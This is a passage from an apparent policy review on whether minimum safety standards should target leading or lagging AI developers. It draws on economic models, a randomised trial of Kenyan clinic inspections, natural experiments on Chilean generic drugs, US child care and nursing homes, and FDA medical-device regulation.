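In this model, a safety floor for the finished products has no effect if the businesses already exceed it, while a higher floor raises safety without reducing the provider's investment. A floor for the provider may lead the businesses to invest less in safety, but total safety investment does not fall. If either floor is too strict, businesses may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market. In an appendix to the paper, shifting existing liability from the businesses to the provider changes neither side's investment, because the provider passes the cost on in its fees.

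Tsoy assumes that the businesses, which are the provider's customers, have identical costs. This leaves out differences between, say, an efficient travel agency and an inefficient one. Allowing such differences makes the results harder to interpret but does not change them much.

A more important limitation for choosing between regulating leaders and laggards is that the analysis of floors has only one AI provider. An appendix adds competing providers and open-weight models, which lower the fees a provider can charge but do not change how much it invests. Businesses that use an open-weight model generally end up with less safety training in total, because no provider is investing on their behalf. But the paper includes no case in which one provider meets a floor and another fails it, so its results cannot be used to predict whether a floor would drive out a low-cost developer or push a leader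 to improve.

### Rewarding developers who beat the pass mark

A regulator could pay for extra safety if buyers do not. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) starts from the criticism that a pass mark gives developers no reason to exceed it.

Their proposal keeps the pass mark and adds a contest. Developers may release any model that passes. The regulator then pairs the passing models at random, and the safer model in each pair wins a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Economists call this an all-pay auction because the losers cannot recover the money they spent on safety.

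A developer that values the premium at v should spend this much beyond the cost of passing:

v × F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

F(v) is the share of participating developers that value the premium at less than v. It is also the chance that a developer with value v wins. The formula balances that chance against the cost of trying to raise it.

Suppose passing costs $30 million, and participants value the premium at amounts spread evenly between zero and $50 million. A developer that values it at $40 million should spend $16 million beyond the cost of passing and has an 80% chance of winning. One that values it at $10 million should spend only $1 million extra.

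The premium can also attract developers that would otherwise stay out. A developer that values release at $28 million would lose $2 million by spending only enough to pass. If it also values the premium at $20 million, it should spend $34 million in total for a 40% chance of winning the premium, which leaves an expected profit of $2 million.

In simulations, the auction raised compliance spending by about 20% and participation by about 15% compared with a pass mark alone. Bornstein and colleagues drew the developers' valuations from standard probability distributions, so these figures do not show how real companies would respond.

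Their only test on real data was of the assumption that better compliance costs more. They trained image classifiers to identify gender. When they increased the share of training photographs from a racial minority from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal error rates between racial groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. This supports the assumption for one kind of fairness, if minority data is costly to collect, but it provides little evidence about the cost of resisting jailbreaks.

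The auction would give leaders a reason to keep improving while the pass mark constrains the laggards. But it assumes every developer gets the same amount of safety for the same spending, and it ignores how capable the models are. A weak model with excellent safeguards could win the premium even though it posed little danger without them. Random pairing can also be unfair, since the second-safest model gets nothing if it is paired with the safest. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the pairing many times or paying according to rank.

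### Evaluation, delay and early access

A government could make developers wait before releasing a model instead of requiring a test. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) compares the two rules in a race between two developers. Their models improve with time, but the first to release gets a larger share of the market, so both release too early. Qi argues that a minimum standard can correct this, whereas a mandatory delay makes released models worse. Developers have to freeze their models when the waiting period begins, so Qi expects them to freeze them earlier to keep their place in the race.

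An equal delay for all developers does not change when moving first becomes worthwhile, because it reduces the payoffs from leading and following in the same proportion. Developers would freeze their models on the date they would otherwise have released them, and release the same models later. Qi derives this unchanged condition but then subtracts the waiting period from the date anyway, so the argument about delay does not hold up.

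The argument for a minimum standard is sounder, but it depends on a regulator that can measure quality and knows the best level to require. It also depends on better models doing less harm. That may be true of harm from ordinary errors, but a model that gets better at biology or hacking may become more dangerous.

Whether a delay helps also depends on who can use the model in the meantime. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models one developer whose new system can help both to attack software and to repair it. Attackers only have to find a flaw and write code that exploits it, while defenders have to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. Defenders do best if they get the system first, because releasing it to everyone at once preserves the attackers' advantage and withholding it from everyone gives defenders no lead. Mozilla,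 for example, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release.

Landolt and colleagues based the numbers in their model on data about real vulnerabilities and on a panel of language models' estimates of AI capabilities. This makes the example more realistic but does not test its prediction.

The model also has no competing developers, so attackers stay a generation behind until the developer releases its system to the public. In practice, a rival could release a comparable open-weight model during the waiting period and end the defenders' advantage. Delaying only frontier developers would therefore protect defenders at most until lagging developers catch up.

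## A randomised trial of minimum standards in Kenyan clinics

Economic models differ on whether a minimum standard makes the best sellers improve or cut back. *Randomized Regulation* (Bedoya, Das and Dolinger, 2023) reports the first randomised trial of a regulatory reform in health care, in which Kenya introduced a standard for clinics and hospitals in some places, chosen at random.

### How the trial worked

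Before the reform, regulators inspected about 4% of facilities a year, and only private ones. Most private facilities were small, averaging 11 patients a day, and 53% had no valid licence. Public facilities made up 30% of the total but handled 71% of visits. They charged about $0.70 a visit, compared with $8.40 at private ones (in dollars adjusted for local prices).

The new standard was a checklist of 471 items, ranging from waste bins and written cleaning procedures to incubators and delivery beds. Inspectors gave each facility, public or private, a percentage score. A facility that scored 10% or less, or had no licence, was supposed to close immediately. One that scored 11–40% had three months to improve before the next inspection, and one that scored 41–60% had six. Facilities in these two bands were supposed to close if they had not reached a higher band by their third inspection. Facilities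 above 60% faced no risk of closure.

The minimum standard was very demanding. Before the reform, facilities scored 36% on average, and 97% scored 60% or less. The regulators had learned from pilot tests that almost all facilities would fall short, but they insisted on keeping the standard high.

The researchers randomised whole markets because regulating one clinic affects its neighbours. If an inspector closes a clinic, its patients go elsewhere, and nearby clinics may improve to attract them. Comparing inspected and uninspected clinics in the same town would mix these spillovers with the direct effect of inspection. They therefore grouped all 1,348 facilities in three counties into 273 markets, each within 4 km of a central point, since about three quarters of patients lived that close to their clinic.

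Inspectors enforced the standard in 90 markets. In another 96, they enforced it and also displayed each facility's result as a letter grade from A to D. Existing practice continued in the remaining 87. The inspections ran from November 2016 to December 2017. Three to eight months later, a separate survey team scored nearly every facility in all three groups.

### Quality, prices and access

Facilities in the inspected markets scored 5.2 points higher than those in the control markets, a gain of 0.49 standard deviations. The gain for the average patient was smaller, 0.33 standard deviations, because busier facilities improved less. According to the World Bank's *A Global Model for Improved Patient Safety*, 51% of facilities in the inspected markets scored below 40%, compared with 70% in the control markets.

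The table gives the average in the control markets, followed by how much the inspected markets differed from it. Differences in parentheses could easily be due to chance.

| Facilities open at the end | Safety score | Price per visit | Visits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.5, +5.2 | $4.07, +$0.97 | 20.8, (+1.5) |
| Public | 39.8, +2.8 | $0.64, (−$0.05) | 41.1, +7.8 |
| Private, licensed | 36.7, +6.8 | $6.39, (+$1.09) | 15.8, (−2.0) |
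| Private, unlicensed | 30.1, +4.9 | $4.97, +$1.60 | 6.3, (−0.5) |

The average facility's price rose by 24%, but the average patient paid about the same as before. The increases were largest at private clinics with few patients, while visits to public facilities rose by 19%. Total visits did not fall, and poorer patients were as well represented in the inspected markets as elsewhere. By contrast, a stricter standard for medicines in Chile raised the average price paid by 13%, according to *Quality Regulation and Competition*.

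Prices did not rise for all patients in Kenya, but those at unlicensed clinics paid about 28% more in the inspected markets than in the control markets, though the clinics they visited were also somewhat better.

Bedoya and colleagues attributed 87% of the average patient's gain to improvements within existing facilities and only 5% to the exit of below-average ones. The closures could not have achieved much more, because the clinics that closed had treated less than 3% of patients.

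### Closed clinics reopened or were soon replaced

The government closed 45% of the unlicensed private clinics in the inspected markets at some point, compared with 7% of the licensed ones. But by the end of the trial, clinics that had started without a licence were only 8.9 percentage points more likely to be no longer operating than similar clinics in the control markets, where the figure was 24%. Many of the closed clinics had reopened, mostly without getting a licence.

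Clinics that were unlicensed at the start lost 43% of their patients. But new unlicensed clinics opened, and by the end, unlicensed clinics each saw about as many patients as those in the control markets. The share of private facilities with a licence was 7.7 percentage points higher than the 50% in the control markets, though this could be due to chance. The standard therefore improved the bottom of the market, as the table shows, without shrinking it much.

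Tama, Khayoni and colleagues (2021), in *What Lies Behind Successful Regulation?*, interviewed 77 officials, inspectors and health workers about what helped and hindered the inspection programme. Enforcing closures was one of the main problems they found. So many facilities lacked valid licences that officials gave those with expired ones 90 days to renew. Strikes by public doctors and nurses then made officials reluctant to close private clinics. County health officers were supposed to carry out the closures, but some lived in the same villages as the owners and feared retaliation, and some county officials owned clinics themselves. The ministry eventually sent someone from Nairobi instead, which caused delays of up to six months. The 385 closure visits shut 176 facilities and many departments within others.

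Inspection itself went better. The programme chose the best 12 candidates from its training course as inspectors and gave them tablets that calculated the scores, and World Bank staff made spot checks. Health workers said bribery had been common under the old system and was now rare. Tama and colleagues doubt that a national programme could control bribery as well without outside oversight.

Unlicensed clinics were still common years later. In June 2025, Capital FM reported that a national campaign had closed 728 facilities since March (*KMPDC intensifies health facility inspections to safeguard patient safety*, 2025). In August, the regulator announced that it had closed 544 unlicensed premises (Gichigi, *KMPDC shuts down 544 unlicensed health facilities across Kenya*, 2025).

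### Why the best clinics improved too

Scores rose at least as much at the top of the quality range as at the bottom, which is the most important result for choosing whether to target leaders or laggards. The difference in gains was clearest in markets with 11 or more facilities, where scores at the top rose more.

This comparison does not show which clinics improved, so the researchers also estimated each private clinic's risk of closure from its characteristics before the trial. Low-risk clinics gained 7.6 points and high-risk ones gained 5.5, though the gap could be due to chance. Facilities that scored above 50 gained 6.9 points, even though the government closed only three of them.

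Bedoya and colleagues consider three explanations. The first is that clinics were simply complying with the rule. If so, they should have started with the cheapest items, such as printed procedures. Completing all of these would have raised the average score by 34 points, enough to remove the threat of closure. Compliance rose by 3.4 points on the cheapest items, 7.4 on medium-cost ones and 6.3 on the most expensive. Clinics also did not cluster just above the 40% threshold.

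This is good evidence that clinics weren't gaming the scoring system, but it does not rule out fear of the inspectors as a motive. An owner who expected another visit might well have bought equipment without working out which items earned the most points for the money. Bedoya and colleagues accept that some owners may have invested because they overestimated the risk of closure.

Scores rose by 4.9 points with displayed grades and 5.4 without them, which is no real difference. Displaying grades should have helped if patients had lacked information about quality, but few patients noticed the grades. Despite 65,000 flyers, the share who had seen a scorecard was only 8 percentage points higher than in the control markets. Patients also seem to have known something about quality already, since before the trial each extra point on the checklist was associated with a price about 15 cents higher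 at private clinics.

The researchers favour the third explanation, market power. This is Ronnen's mechanism, in which better clinics invest to stay ahead when weaker ones catch up. It fits the large gains among the best clinics, and private clinics also improved more in markets with more public facilities. In Exemplars in Global Health's *Kenya shows how clear regulations and regular inspections improve quality*, Das attributes the broad improvement partly to clinics knowing that others nearby were improving.

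The price changes only partly support this. At 15 cents a point, the average private clinic's improvement was worth about 95 cents a visit to patients, but its price rose by $1.46. Busier clinics raised their prices less, so the average private patient paid about 40 cents more for an improvement worth about 90 cents. That patient got a better deal, as Ronnen predicts, although the price estimates are imprecise.

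Public clinics improved too, and they don't set their own prices or make profits, so Ronnen's mechanism cannot be the whole explanation. Bedoya and colleagues call their results on mechanisms speculative and say they did not design the experiment to test any particular mechanism. They also consider whether more altruistic staff, who ran better clinics to begin with, responded more to the inspectors' feedback. They think this is less likely, because earlier programmes that gave feedback had little effect and the control clinics had the checklist too, but they cannot rule it out.

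The biggest problem with treating the trial as a test of Ronnen's theory is that the leading clinics also had to improve to meet the minimum standard. Only about 3% of facilities started above 60%. A clinic scoring 50% was well above average, but under the rules it still had to close if it did not pass 60% by its third inspection. Inspectors completed all three inspections at only 6% of facilities, but clinics could not have known that in advance. The trial shows that the clinics under the least pressure improved at least as much as the rest, but it provides almost no evidence about clinics that already met the standard.

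### From clinics to AI developers

The trial is therefore better evidence for a demanding standard that applies to every AI developer than for one that applies only to laggards. It included no markets where inspectors visited only the worst clinics, so nobody knows whether the best clinics would have improved if the government had not inspected them.

Most of the gain in Kenya came from clinics that stayed open. A safeguard standard for AI might likewise do most of its good by improving widely used models. But measuring the benefit per patient makes more sense for infections than for weapons. A clinic with three patients a day can harm only a few people, whereas a capable model with few users and no safeguards could be enough for an attacker. If such models stayed available, as unlicensed clinics did, a large improvement in average safety would be less reassuring.

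Patients in Kenya also paid more for a safer clinic. If the best clinics improved because they were competing for those patients, leading AI developers may not respond the same way to a standard for safeguards that mainly protect people other than their customers.

Public clinics also made the reform easier on patients. Since 98% of patients were in markets with a public facility, most had a cheap alternative if their private clinic closed or raised its prices. Free versions of the leading chatbots might give ordinary users of a banned AI model a similar alternative, but they would not help a business that had built its product on cheap access to that model.

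Enforcement would probably be harder for AI. Kenyan officials struggled to keep clinics closed even though a clinic has an address and its neighbours can see whether it is open. A government cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and it may have little power over a foreign developer. But training a capable model from scratch costs far more than opening a one-room clinic, so new developers might be slower to replace those that leave, although adapting an existing open-weight model costs much less than training a new one.

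The checklist measured inputs such as equipment, supplies and paperwork, and the researchers had no data on infections or deaths. They used what patients paid for higher-scoring clinics to estimate that the benefits of a scaled-up programme would be about ten times its cost. The survey team also watched more than 19,000 clinical interactions and found no significant change in how well staff followed infection-control practices. Before the trial, staff followed hand-hygiene rules 2% of the time.

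Tama and colleagues note that the inputs on inspection checklists often correlate poorly with the quality of care. Better standards can still save lives. In *The Hidden Health Care Crisis Behind Bars*, a randomised trial in US jails, Alsan and Yang (2025) found that health care accreditation reduced deaths, although accreditation is not a legal minimum.

An AI regulator that checked only whether developers had safety policies and testing teams would also be measuring inputs. Attacking a model, as FAR.AI did, comes closer to measuring how well the public is protected.

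## Natural experiments on exit and prices

Many of the clinics that Kenyan officials closed soon reopened, so the trial offers little evidence about standards that remove products permanently. To study those standards, economists have relied mainly on natural experiments, in which a rule applies to some places or products before others for reasons largely unrelated to the outcome. The places or products covered later show roughly what would have happened to the others without the rule.

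In theory, a minimum standard can raise prices by driving out competitors or lower them by making products more alike. A natural experiment can show which effect was larger in a real market, given the costs firms faced.

The main threat to these natural experiments is that governments often adopt rules where the market is already changing. If parents in one state come to want better child care, they may pay for better centres and also vote for stricter rules, so the centres would have improved even without the rules. In *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care*, Hotz and Xiao (2011) found that the estimated effects of US child-care rules often changed sign once they controlled for permanent differences between states and for nationwide trends. These controls still don't remove the bias if something else changes in a state at the same time as its rules.

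### Generic drugs in Chile

During the 2010s, Chile began requiring makers of generic drugs to prove that patients absorb their product at the same rate and to the same extent as the original. Officials expected this to lower prices. Unbranded generics cost about a tenth as much as the original drugs but made up less than 30% of sales, partly because buyers did not trust them. If the test led buyers to trust generics, they would compete harder with the brands, much as a narrower quality gap intensifies competition in Ronnen's model.

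In *Quality Regulation and Competition*, Atal, Cuesta and Sæthre studied the reform using data from 2010 to 2017 on 115 active ingredients, treating each ingredient as a separate market. The government set different deadlines for different ingredients and mostly enforced them when a drug's five-year licence came up for renewal. If the deadline was the end of 2013, a drug licensed in 2009 had to pass by 2014, while a rival licensed in 2012 had until 2017. Renewal dates for drugs already on the market depended on when they were first licensed, so those dates probably had little to do with later market trends. Prices and the number of drugs also showed no unusual movement before the deadlines.

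Once fully in force, the reform reduced the number of drugs by 21% and raised the average price paid by 13%. In markets with below-median revenue, the number fell by 30% and the price rose by 26%. In larger markets, the number fell by 13% and the price rose by about 5%, an increase that could be due to chance. More than half of the overall price increase came from drugs that had been on sale all along and now faced fewer competitors. The clearest price increases were among unbranded generics, the cheapest drugs. Total sales did not change significantly.

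The cost of testing explains much of the exit. A test cost between $48,000 and $240,000 per drug, while the median drug had brought in $99,100 in 2010. Atal and colleagues estimate a typical cost of about $185,000 for drugs made in developing countries, which is equivalent to about $9,300 a year at their discount rate of 5%. With the profit margins they estimate for generics, a drug needs annual sales of roughly $40,000 to $50,000 to cover this. About a third of the drugs had sales below $48,000, so their makers had reason to withdraw them even if the drugs would have passed.

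More than half of the generics in Chile that needed a bioequivalence certificate did not obtain one, according to Boston University's summary of *The implementation of the bioequivalence certification policy in Chile* (Kaplan, Cárdenas and colleagues, 2019). Some active ingredients had few or no certified products.

### How buyers could gain despite higher prices

To find out whether buyers were better off, Atal and colleagues fitted a model of the market to the data. They estimate that 67% of unbranded generics and 96% of branded ones already met the standard before the reform. They infer this from which drugs left the market. A maker would normally pay to test a profitable drug, so if it withdrew the drug instead, the drug probably could not pass.

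Before the reform, about a third of unbranded generics were substandard, and buyers valued all of them less because they could not tell which ones were. After the reform, every generic still on the market had passed testing. The estimated total gain in the model is $35–63 million a year, or about 3–5%, depending on whether buyers' remaining distrust of generics reflects a real drawback or a mistake. Testing costs reduced the gain by $8–9 million because they also drove out some good drugs.

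This estimate is less secure than the findings on exit and prices. The model predicts that buyers switch to unbranded generics, but the sales data show no significant increase in those generics' market share. An earlier version of *Quality Regulation and Competition* found no significant effect on the observed measures of drug quality. Those measures mostly concern safety, though, while the new test concerned whether the drugs work as well as the originals. The 2018 version concluded that compliance costs had overturned the intended benefits for competition. The 2022 version also finds that competition suffered, but concludes that buyers gained more from better quality than they lost from weaker competition. That conclusion depends heavily on how much the model assumes buyers value quality.

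The model also assumes that makers cannot improve a substandard drug. AI developers can often fix a model that fails a safeguard test, so fewer AI models might leave the market because they cannot pass, though some might still leave because testing costs too much.

### Subsidised tests and disclosure

The model can also estimate what would have happened under different rules. In one simulation, the government pays for some or all of the testing. In another, it replaces the ban with disclosure, so makers can sell drugs that have not passed, but buyers can see which ones have. The table compares each policy with no regulation, using the lower of the two estimates of the gains.

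| Policy | Firms selling unbranded generics | Their average price | Buyers' gain per year | Total gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, makers pay for tests | −28% | +30% | $36.1 million | $35.3 million |
| Ban, half of the cost subsidised | −24% | +23% | $38.0 million | $34.0 million |
| Ban, all of the cost subsidised | −20% | +13% | $40.3 million | $33.4 million |
| Disclosure, makers pay for tests | −4% | +19% | $36.7 million | $31.1 million |

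A subsidy keeps more firms in the market, which limits price increases and helps buyers. The total gain falls slightly because more firms spend money on tests and on staying in the market, and because the model adds 20% to the cost of every public dollar. Subsidies help most in small markets, where the ban reduces the total number of firms by about 33% if firms pay for the tests and by 18% if the government does. In large markets, the ban reduces the number by 18% without a subsidy and 13% with one. A government could therefore reserve its subsidies for products with few buyers.

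Disclosure prevents most of the exit, and buyers gain about as much as under the ban. The ban produces a larger total gain only because fewer firms are left to pay the fixed costs of testing and selling drugs.

The Chilean results are a good argument for disclosure when a bad product harms its buyer. Patients avoid a drug that has not passed, so leaving it on sale does limited damage, but attackers might seek out AI models that failed. The results therefore support publishing scores for everyday errors more than replacing a ban with disclosure for the most dangerous failures.

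### Child care in the United States

US states usually regulate the inputs to child care rather than its quality directly. For example, they limit how many infants each worker may look after and set how much education a centre's director must have. Hotz and Xiao compared these rules with census records of child-care centres in 1987, 1992 and 1997.

The average state limit was about 4.4 infants per worker. Lowering the limit by one infant reduced the number of centres in the average zip code by 9–11%, and requiring directors to have one more year of schooling reduced the number by 3–4%. The number of centres nationally grew by about half over the decade, so these reductions are relative to how many centres there would otherwise have been. Stricter rules discouraged new centres from opening and led existing ones to close, and the remaining centres did not hire more workers to make up the difference.

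The losses were concentrated in poorer areas. Hotz and Xiao's estimates imply that in a zip code with a median household income of $20,000, allowing one fewer infant per worker reduced the number of centres by about 0.4. The average zip code had about four. The effect disappeared at an income of about $42,000 and became positive above that. This may be because richer parents were willing to pay for the extra staff and poorer parents could not afford to.

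The measure of quality was the share of centres accredited by a national association, whose requirements are well above any state's minimum. Allowing one fewer infant per worker raised this share, which averaged 9.4% in 1997, by about 4 percentage points. The closure of bad centres cannot explain most of this increase. If a tenth of the centres closed and none of them was accredited, the share would rise only to 10.4%. If the estimate is right, some of the remaining centres must therefore have improved enough to qualify.

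Hotz and Xiao note that this is consistent with Ronnen's prediction that better firms improve to stay ahead. A simpler explanation is that a centre that has to hire more staff is already closer to qualifying for accreditation, so it may apply even if it isn't trying to outdo its competitors. Requiring more schooling for directors did not have the same benefit, and in one specification each additional year required lowered the accreditation rate by 1.7 points. Centres may have cut other spending to pay for better-educated directors.

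Hotz and Xiao conclude that quality improved mainly in richer areas, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on closures. Most differences by income are not statistically significant, and lowering the number of infants per worker raised accreditation by about as much in poor areas as in rich ones.

Some children also moved to less regulated care in family day-care homes, where an owner without employees looks after children at home. When states required more staff in centres, the number of these homes did not change significantly. But each time the limit on infants per centre worker fell by one, the average home's revenue rose by roughly a fifth. Higher fees could explain part of this, but Hotz and Xiao think that the homes also took in more children. They cite research finding that children in centres learn more than those in comparable homes. Measuring quality only in the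 centres that remained would therefore overstate the rules' benefit to children.

### A newer test of the child-care results

Lee, Sojourner and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Child Care Regulations on Child Care Markets*, repeated the analysis with data from 2011 to 2017. They found no significant effect of stricter staffing rules on the total number of providers.

The paper's main new method compares areas within ten miles of a state border. If a strict rule is costly, child care providers should prefer the more lenient side, where they can serve many of the same families at lower cost. The number of providers did not differ significantly between the two sides. In poorer areas, child care employment was higher on the stricter side, possibly because the rules required more workers per child.

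Lee and colleagues also compared Louisiana, which tightened its rule in 2015, with a weighted average of other states whose earlier trends matched its own. According to their conference slides, this comparison showed no significant effect either.

The new results weaken the case that staffing rules cause providers to exit, but they do not refute the older results. Only eight states (counting the District of Columbia) changed their ratios during the period, none by more than about 12%. In the comparison of counties over time, a substantial tightening, from 13 children per worker to 10, reduced the number of providers by an estimated 3%, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a fifth. The number of medium-sized centres fell significantly, mostly in low-income counties, which fits the earlier finding that poorer areas lose the most.

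### Nursing homes, where the best providers cut back

Unlike the child-care studies, Bowblis and Ghattas (2017) followed the best and worst nursing homes separately when New Mexico and Vermont set minimum levels of nurse staffing. They compared homes below the new minimum and homes far above it with other homes that already complied.

Nursing homes below the staffing minimum added staff but used cheaper types of nurse to meet it, while homes far above the minimum reduced their staffing. The rule had little effect on other measures of quality or on whether homes left the market.

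Ronnen's model predicts the opposite for the best firms. The Kenyan results were also different, perhaps because the best-staffed nursing homes already met the standard, while most of the best Kenyan clinics did not. The nursing homes may have treated the minimum as a sign of how much staffing was enough. Part of the change could also be ordinary fluctuation, since a home with unusually many nurses one year will often have fewer the next.

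How well a staffing rule works also depends on which staff it covers. *Do Minimum Quality Standards Improve Quality?* examines US nursing homes from 1996 to 2005. When states required an extra half-hour of licensed nurses' time per resident each day, the quality of care rose by 25%, mainly because the worst homes improved. Minimums for direct-care nurses in general had no significant effect, possibly because homes found ways around them. An AI rule that required a minimum number of safety staff could fail in the same way if developers met it by retitling other employees.

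The table summarizes the four studies that examined exit. A dash means that the study gives no estimate.

| Study and market | Rule | Exit | Price | Quality | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atal and colleagues: generic drugs in Chile | Absorption test for each drug | 21% fewer drugs, 30% in small markets | +13%, +26% in small markets | Higher in the model | Makers of drugs with low sales; buyers in small markets faced the largest price rises |
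| Hotz and Xiao: US child care, 1987–97 | One fewer infant per worker | 9–11% fewer centres | – | Accreditation up about 4 points | Families in poorer areas |
| Lee and colleagues: US child care, 2011–17 | More staff per child | No significant change overall, but fewer medium-sized centres | – | – | Possibly families in low-income counties |
| Bowblis and Ghattas: nursing homes in two US states | Minimum nurse staffing | Little effect | – | More even staffing, little other change | Possibly residents of the best-staffed homes |

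### When exit outweighs better quality

Products are most likely to leave the market when a test has a high fixed cost and there are few buyers to spread it over, which is why the Chilean reform removed a larger share of drugs in small markets than in large ones. An AI evaluation also costs roughly the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. Safeguards that add to the cost of each use, such as classifiers, work more like staffing rules in child care. Having few customers makes these safeguards less of a problem for a developer than having customers who cannot pay higher prices.

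In Chile, a certificate lasts indefinitely, but any change to a drug's formula or production technology requires a new one. AI developers update their models much more often than drug makers change their formulas, so a rule that required a full evaluation of every update could be far more expensive than its initial cost suggests. But Chile often accepts certificates from places with high standards, such as Canada and the European Union. Atal and colleagues estimate that certification cost only about $7,000 for drugs from developed countries, though this figure is very imprecise. Governments could similarly reduce the burden on small developers by accepting one another's AI evaluations.

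A test also does more good when many products would fail it. Every maker has to pay for testing, but removing a product improves quality only if the product was bad. Only 4% of Chile's branded generics were substandard, yet in the simulation the reform reduced the number of firms selling them by 16%, so most of that exit didn't remove bad drugs. Before requiring a test, a regulator can estimate the failure rate by testing a sample of AI models already on the market, and can exempt types of model that almost always pass or are too weak to do much harm.

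The effect of a ban also depends on whether buyers could judge quality beforehand. If they could, the ban takes away a cheap product that some of them knowingly chose. In Chile they could not, and in such cases a ban can make the remaining products more attractive by removing the risk of getting a bad one. A safeguard standard for AI would probably increase demand less, since most users have little reason to pay for protecting strangers. Its benefit would have to come mainly from preventing harm to others, so driving models off the market is easier to justify when they could help with an attack.

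The effect of exit depends on what buyers use instead. Chilean patients could switch to a certified drug, but some American children ended up in less regulated homes. Someone who loses access to a cheap AI service may switch to a better-protected one, or may download an open-weight model and run it without external safeguards. If enough users switched to open-weight models, a minimum standard could make AI use less safe even though every remaining service had passed the test.

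## Studies of how regulation affects innovation by leaders and newcomers

Economists can count the drugs or child-care centres that disappear after a new rule much more easily than the products that nobody develops because of it, though the loss of those products may matter more in the long run. Theorists such as Maxwell expect minimum standards to weaken the incentive to innovate, and economists have looked for such effects among makers of medical devices, French companies, app developers and eBay sellers.

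Most of these researchers counted new products, patents or firms, which does not measure innovation in safety. The exception is a study of medical devices, in which researchers also counted patents that mention safety features.

### The cost of being tested first

Companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell high-risk medical devices in the United States. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), by the economist Ariel Stern, compares the first device of each new kind with those that followed. Stern found that pioneers spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in the approval process, which implies that a pioneer waited about 28 months and a follower about 21. Earlier studies of drugs had found the opposite, that the first company had an advantage with the regulator.

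Stern roughly estimates that the extra delay costs a pioneer at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports evidence from US cancer research that a longer wait to reach the market can weaken the incentive to innovate.

The technology's novelty explained little of the delay. But approval was considerably faster after the FDA published objective guidelines, which suggests that much of the delay came from uncertainty about what evidence the regulator would want. Small firms were also less likely to be pioneers, perhaps because they were less able to afford the delay.

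The comparison covers only devices that won approval, so it misses any that companies abandoned. In a 2013 discussion on IGERT Video Hall, a website where doctoral students presented their research, Stern agreed that pioneers still had economic advantages but said the approval process reduced them.

A rule for frontier AI would impose this delay on the leaders almost by definition, because the most capable model is the first to need tests for its new abilities. Followers could use tests that the leader and the regulator had already developed. If an AI developer expected to stay ahead for only a year, a 7.2-month delay would use up more than half of its lead. AI testing is currently much quicker, and SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra for only three weeks before its release. A regulator could shorten the delay by publishing its tests and pass marks before any model needs them. A safeguard floor for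 all developers would cause less delay if it tested for known weaknesses, such as published jailbreaks.

Testing can also encourage innovation by giving buyers a reason to trust new products. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared medical devices in the EU and the US, and found patterns consistent with valuable learning from the stricter US requirements. An earlier version of the paper estimated that more testing before release could raise the total benefit from these devices in the EU by 20%. In that version's model, the market shut down if regulatory tests provided no information. AI users have adopted new models without such tests, so this benefit of testing is probably smaller for AI.

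### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence, and companies in one survey put the average cost of approval at $75 million. Class II devices usually have to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Showing this cost companies an average of $24 million. Makers of Class I devices generally only have to register their facilities.

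The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower regulatory class. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared these types with similar ones whose class did not change. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and companies could rarely predict when the FDA would act. The table shows the changes relative to the comparison groups.

| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
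|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | Up by 140% or more | +62%, but not significant against the preferred comparison group |
| New firms filing patents | +164% to +284% | +72% |
| Price of related medical procedures | No clear change | −32% |
| Hospitalizations linked to the devices | Possible rise | −61% to −71% |
| Chance of a patent that mentions safety | No robust change | Roughly doubled |

Newcomers gained the most from lighter rules. After the FDA moved devices from Class III to the less regulated Class II, the firms with the least experience of FDA approval submitted about 850% more new devices, compared with about 50% more for the most experienced firms. These increases started from low numbers. The average device type attracted only one new firm every ten years before the change and about seven afterwards.

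This suggests that an approval process protects firms that already know how to get through it. An approval rule that covered only frontier AI developers would burden companies that can afford lawyers and testing staff. A safeguard floor that required the same paperwork from everyone would be hardest on newcomers, even those with good safeguards.

The improvement in safety after devices moved to Class I is more surprising. Rogers attributes it mainly to lawsuits. Compliance with the Class II rules had given manufacturers a defence in court, so removing the rules left them more exposed to suits from injured patients. Large firms, which have assets to lose, became over 150% more likely to file a safety patent in a given year. Small firms responded less, since they can avoid paying large damages by going bankrupt.

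Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022), a blog post about an earlier draft, offers another explanation. A manufacturer that uses the latest technology in a device risks losing its claim that the device is equivalent to an older one, so the Class II rules may have kept safer designs off the market. But in 2015 the FDA relaxed the rules for some devices whose makers had no such legal defence to lose, and Rogers found no improvement in their safety. If the old rules had mainly been blocking safer designs, those devices should have become safer too.

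Rogers uses a crude measure of safety innovation: whether at least one patent for a type of device in a given year mentions safety features. A company that fears lawsuits might mention safety more often without making its devices safer. But hospitalizations also fell, which makes a real improvement more likely.

Lawsuits would probably do less to make AI developers invest in preventing catastrophes. No company could pay for the damage from a major biological attack, and victims might struggle to prove which model the attacker had used. But the result is still a reason not to give developers legal immunity for passing a test, whether the test applies only to frontier developers or to all of them. Rogers suggests that regulators could require small firms to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check the firms' safety.

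The FDA also chose devices that it considered relatively safe. The results depended on how long a type of device had been in use. Rogers estimates that moving a device from Class III to Class II tended to worsen safety if its type was less than about 30 years old, and to improve it after that. For moves from Class II to Class I, the turning point was about 63 years. These ages come from straight lines fitted to scattered data, so they are very rough. They still suggest that testing before release is most useful for new technologies whose failures nobody understands yet, which supports testing frontier models. Regulators could relax requirements for weaker models as they learn how those models fail.

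### Staying below a threshold

A rule for frontier developers must define which developers it covers, and AI rules often use a threshold of computing power or revenue. A developer just below the threshold then has a reason to stay there.

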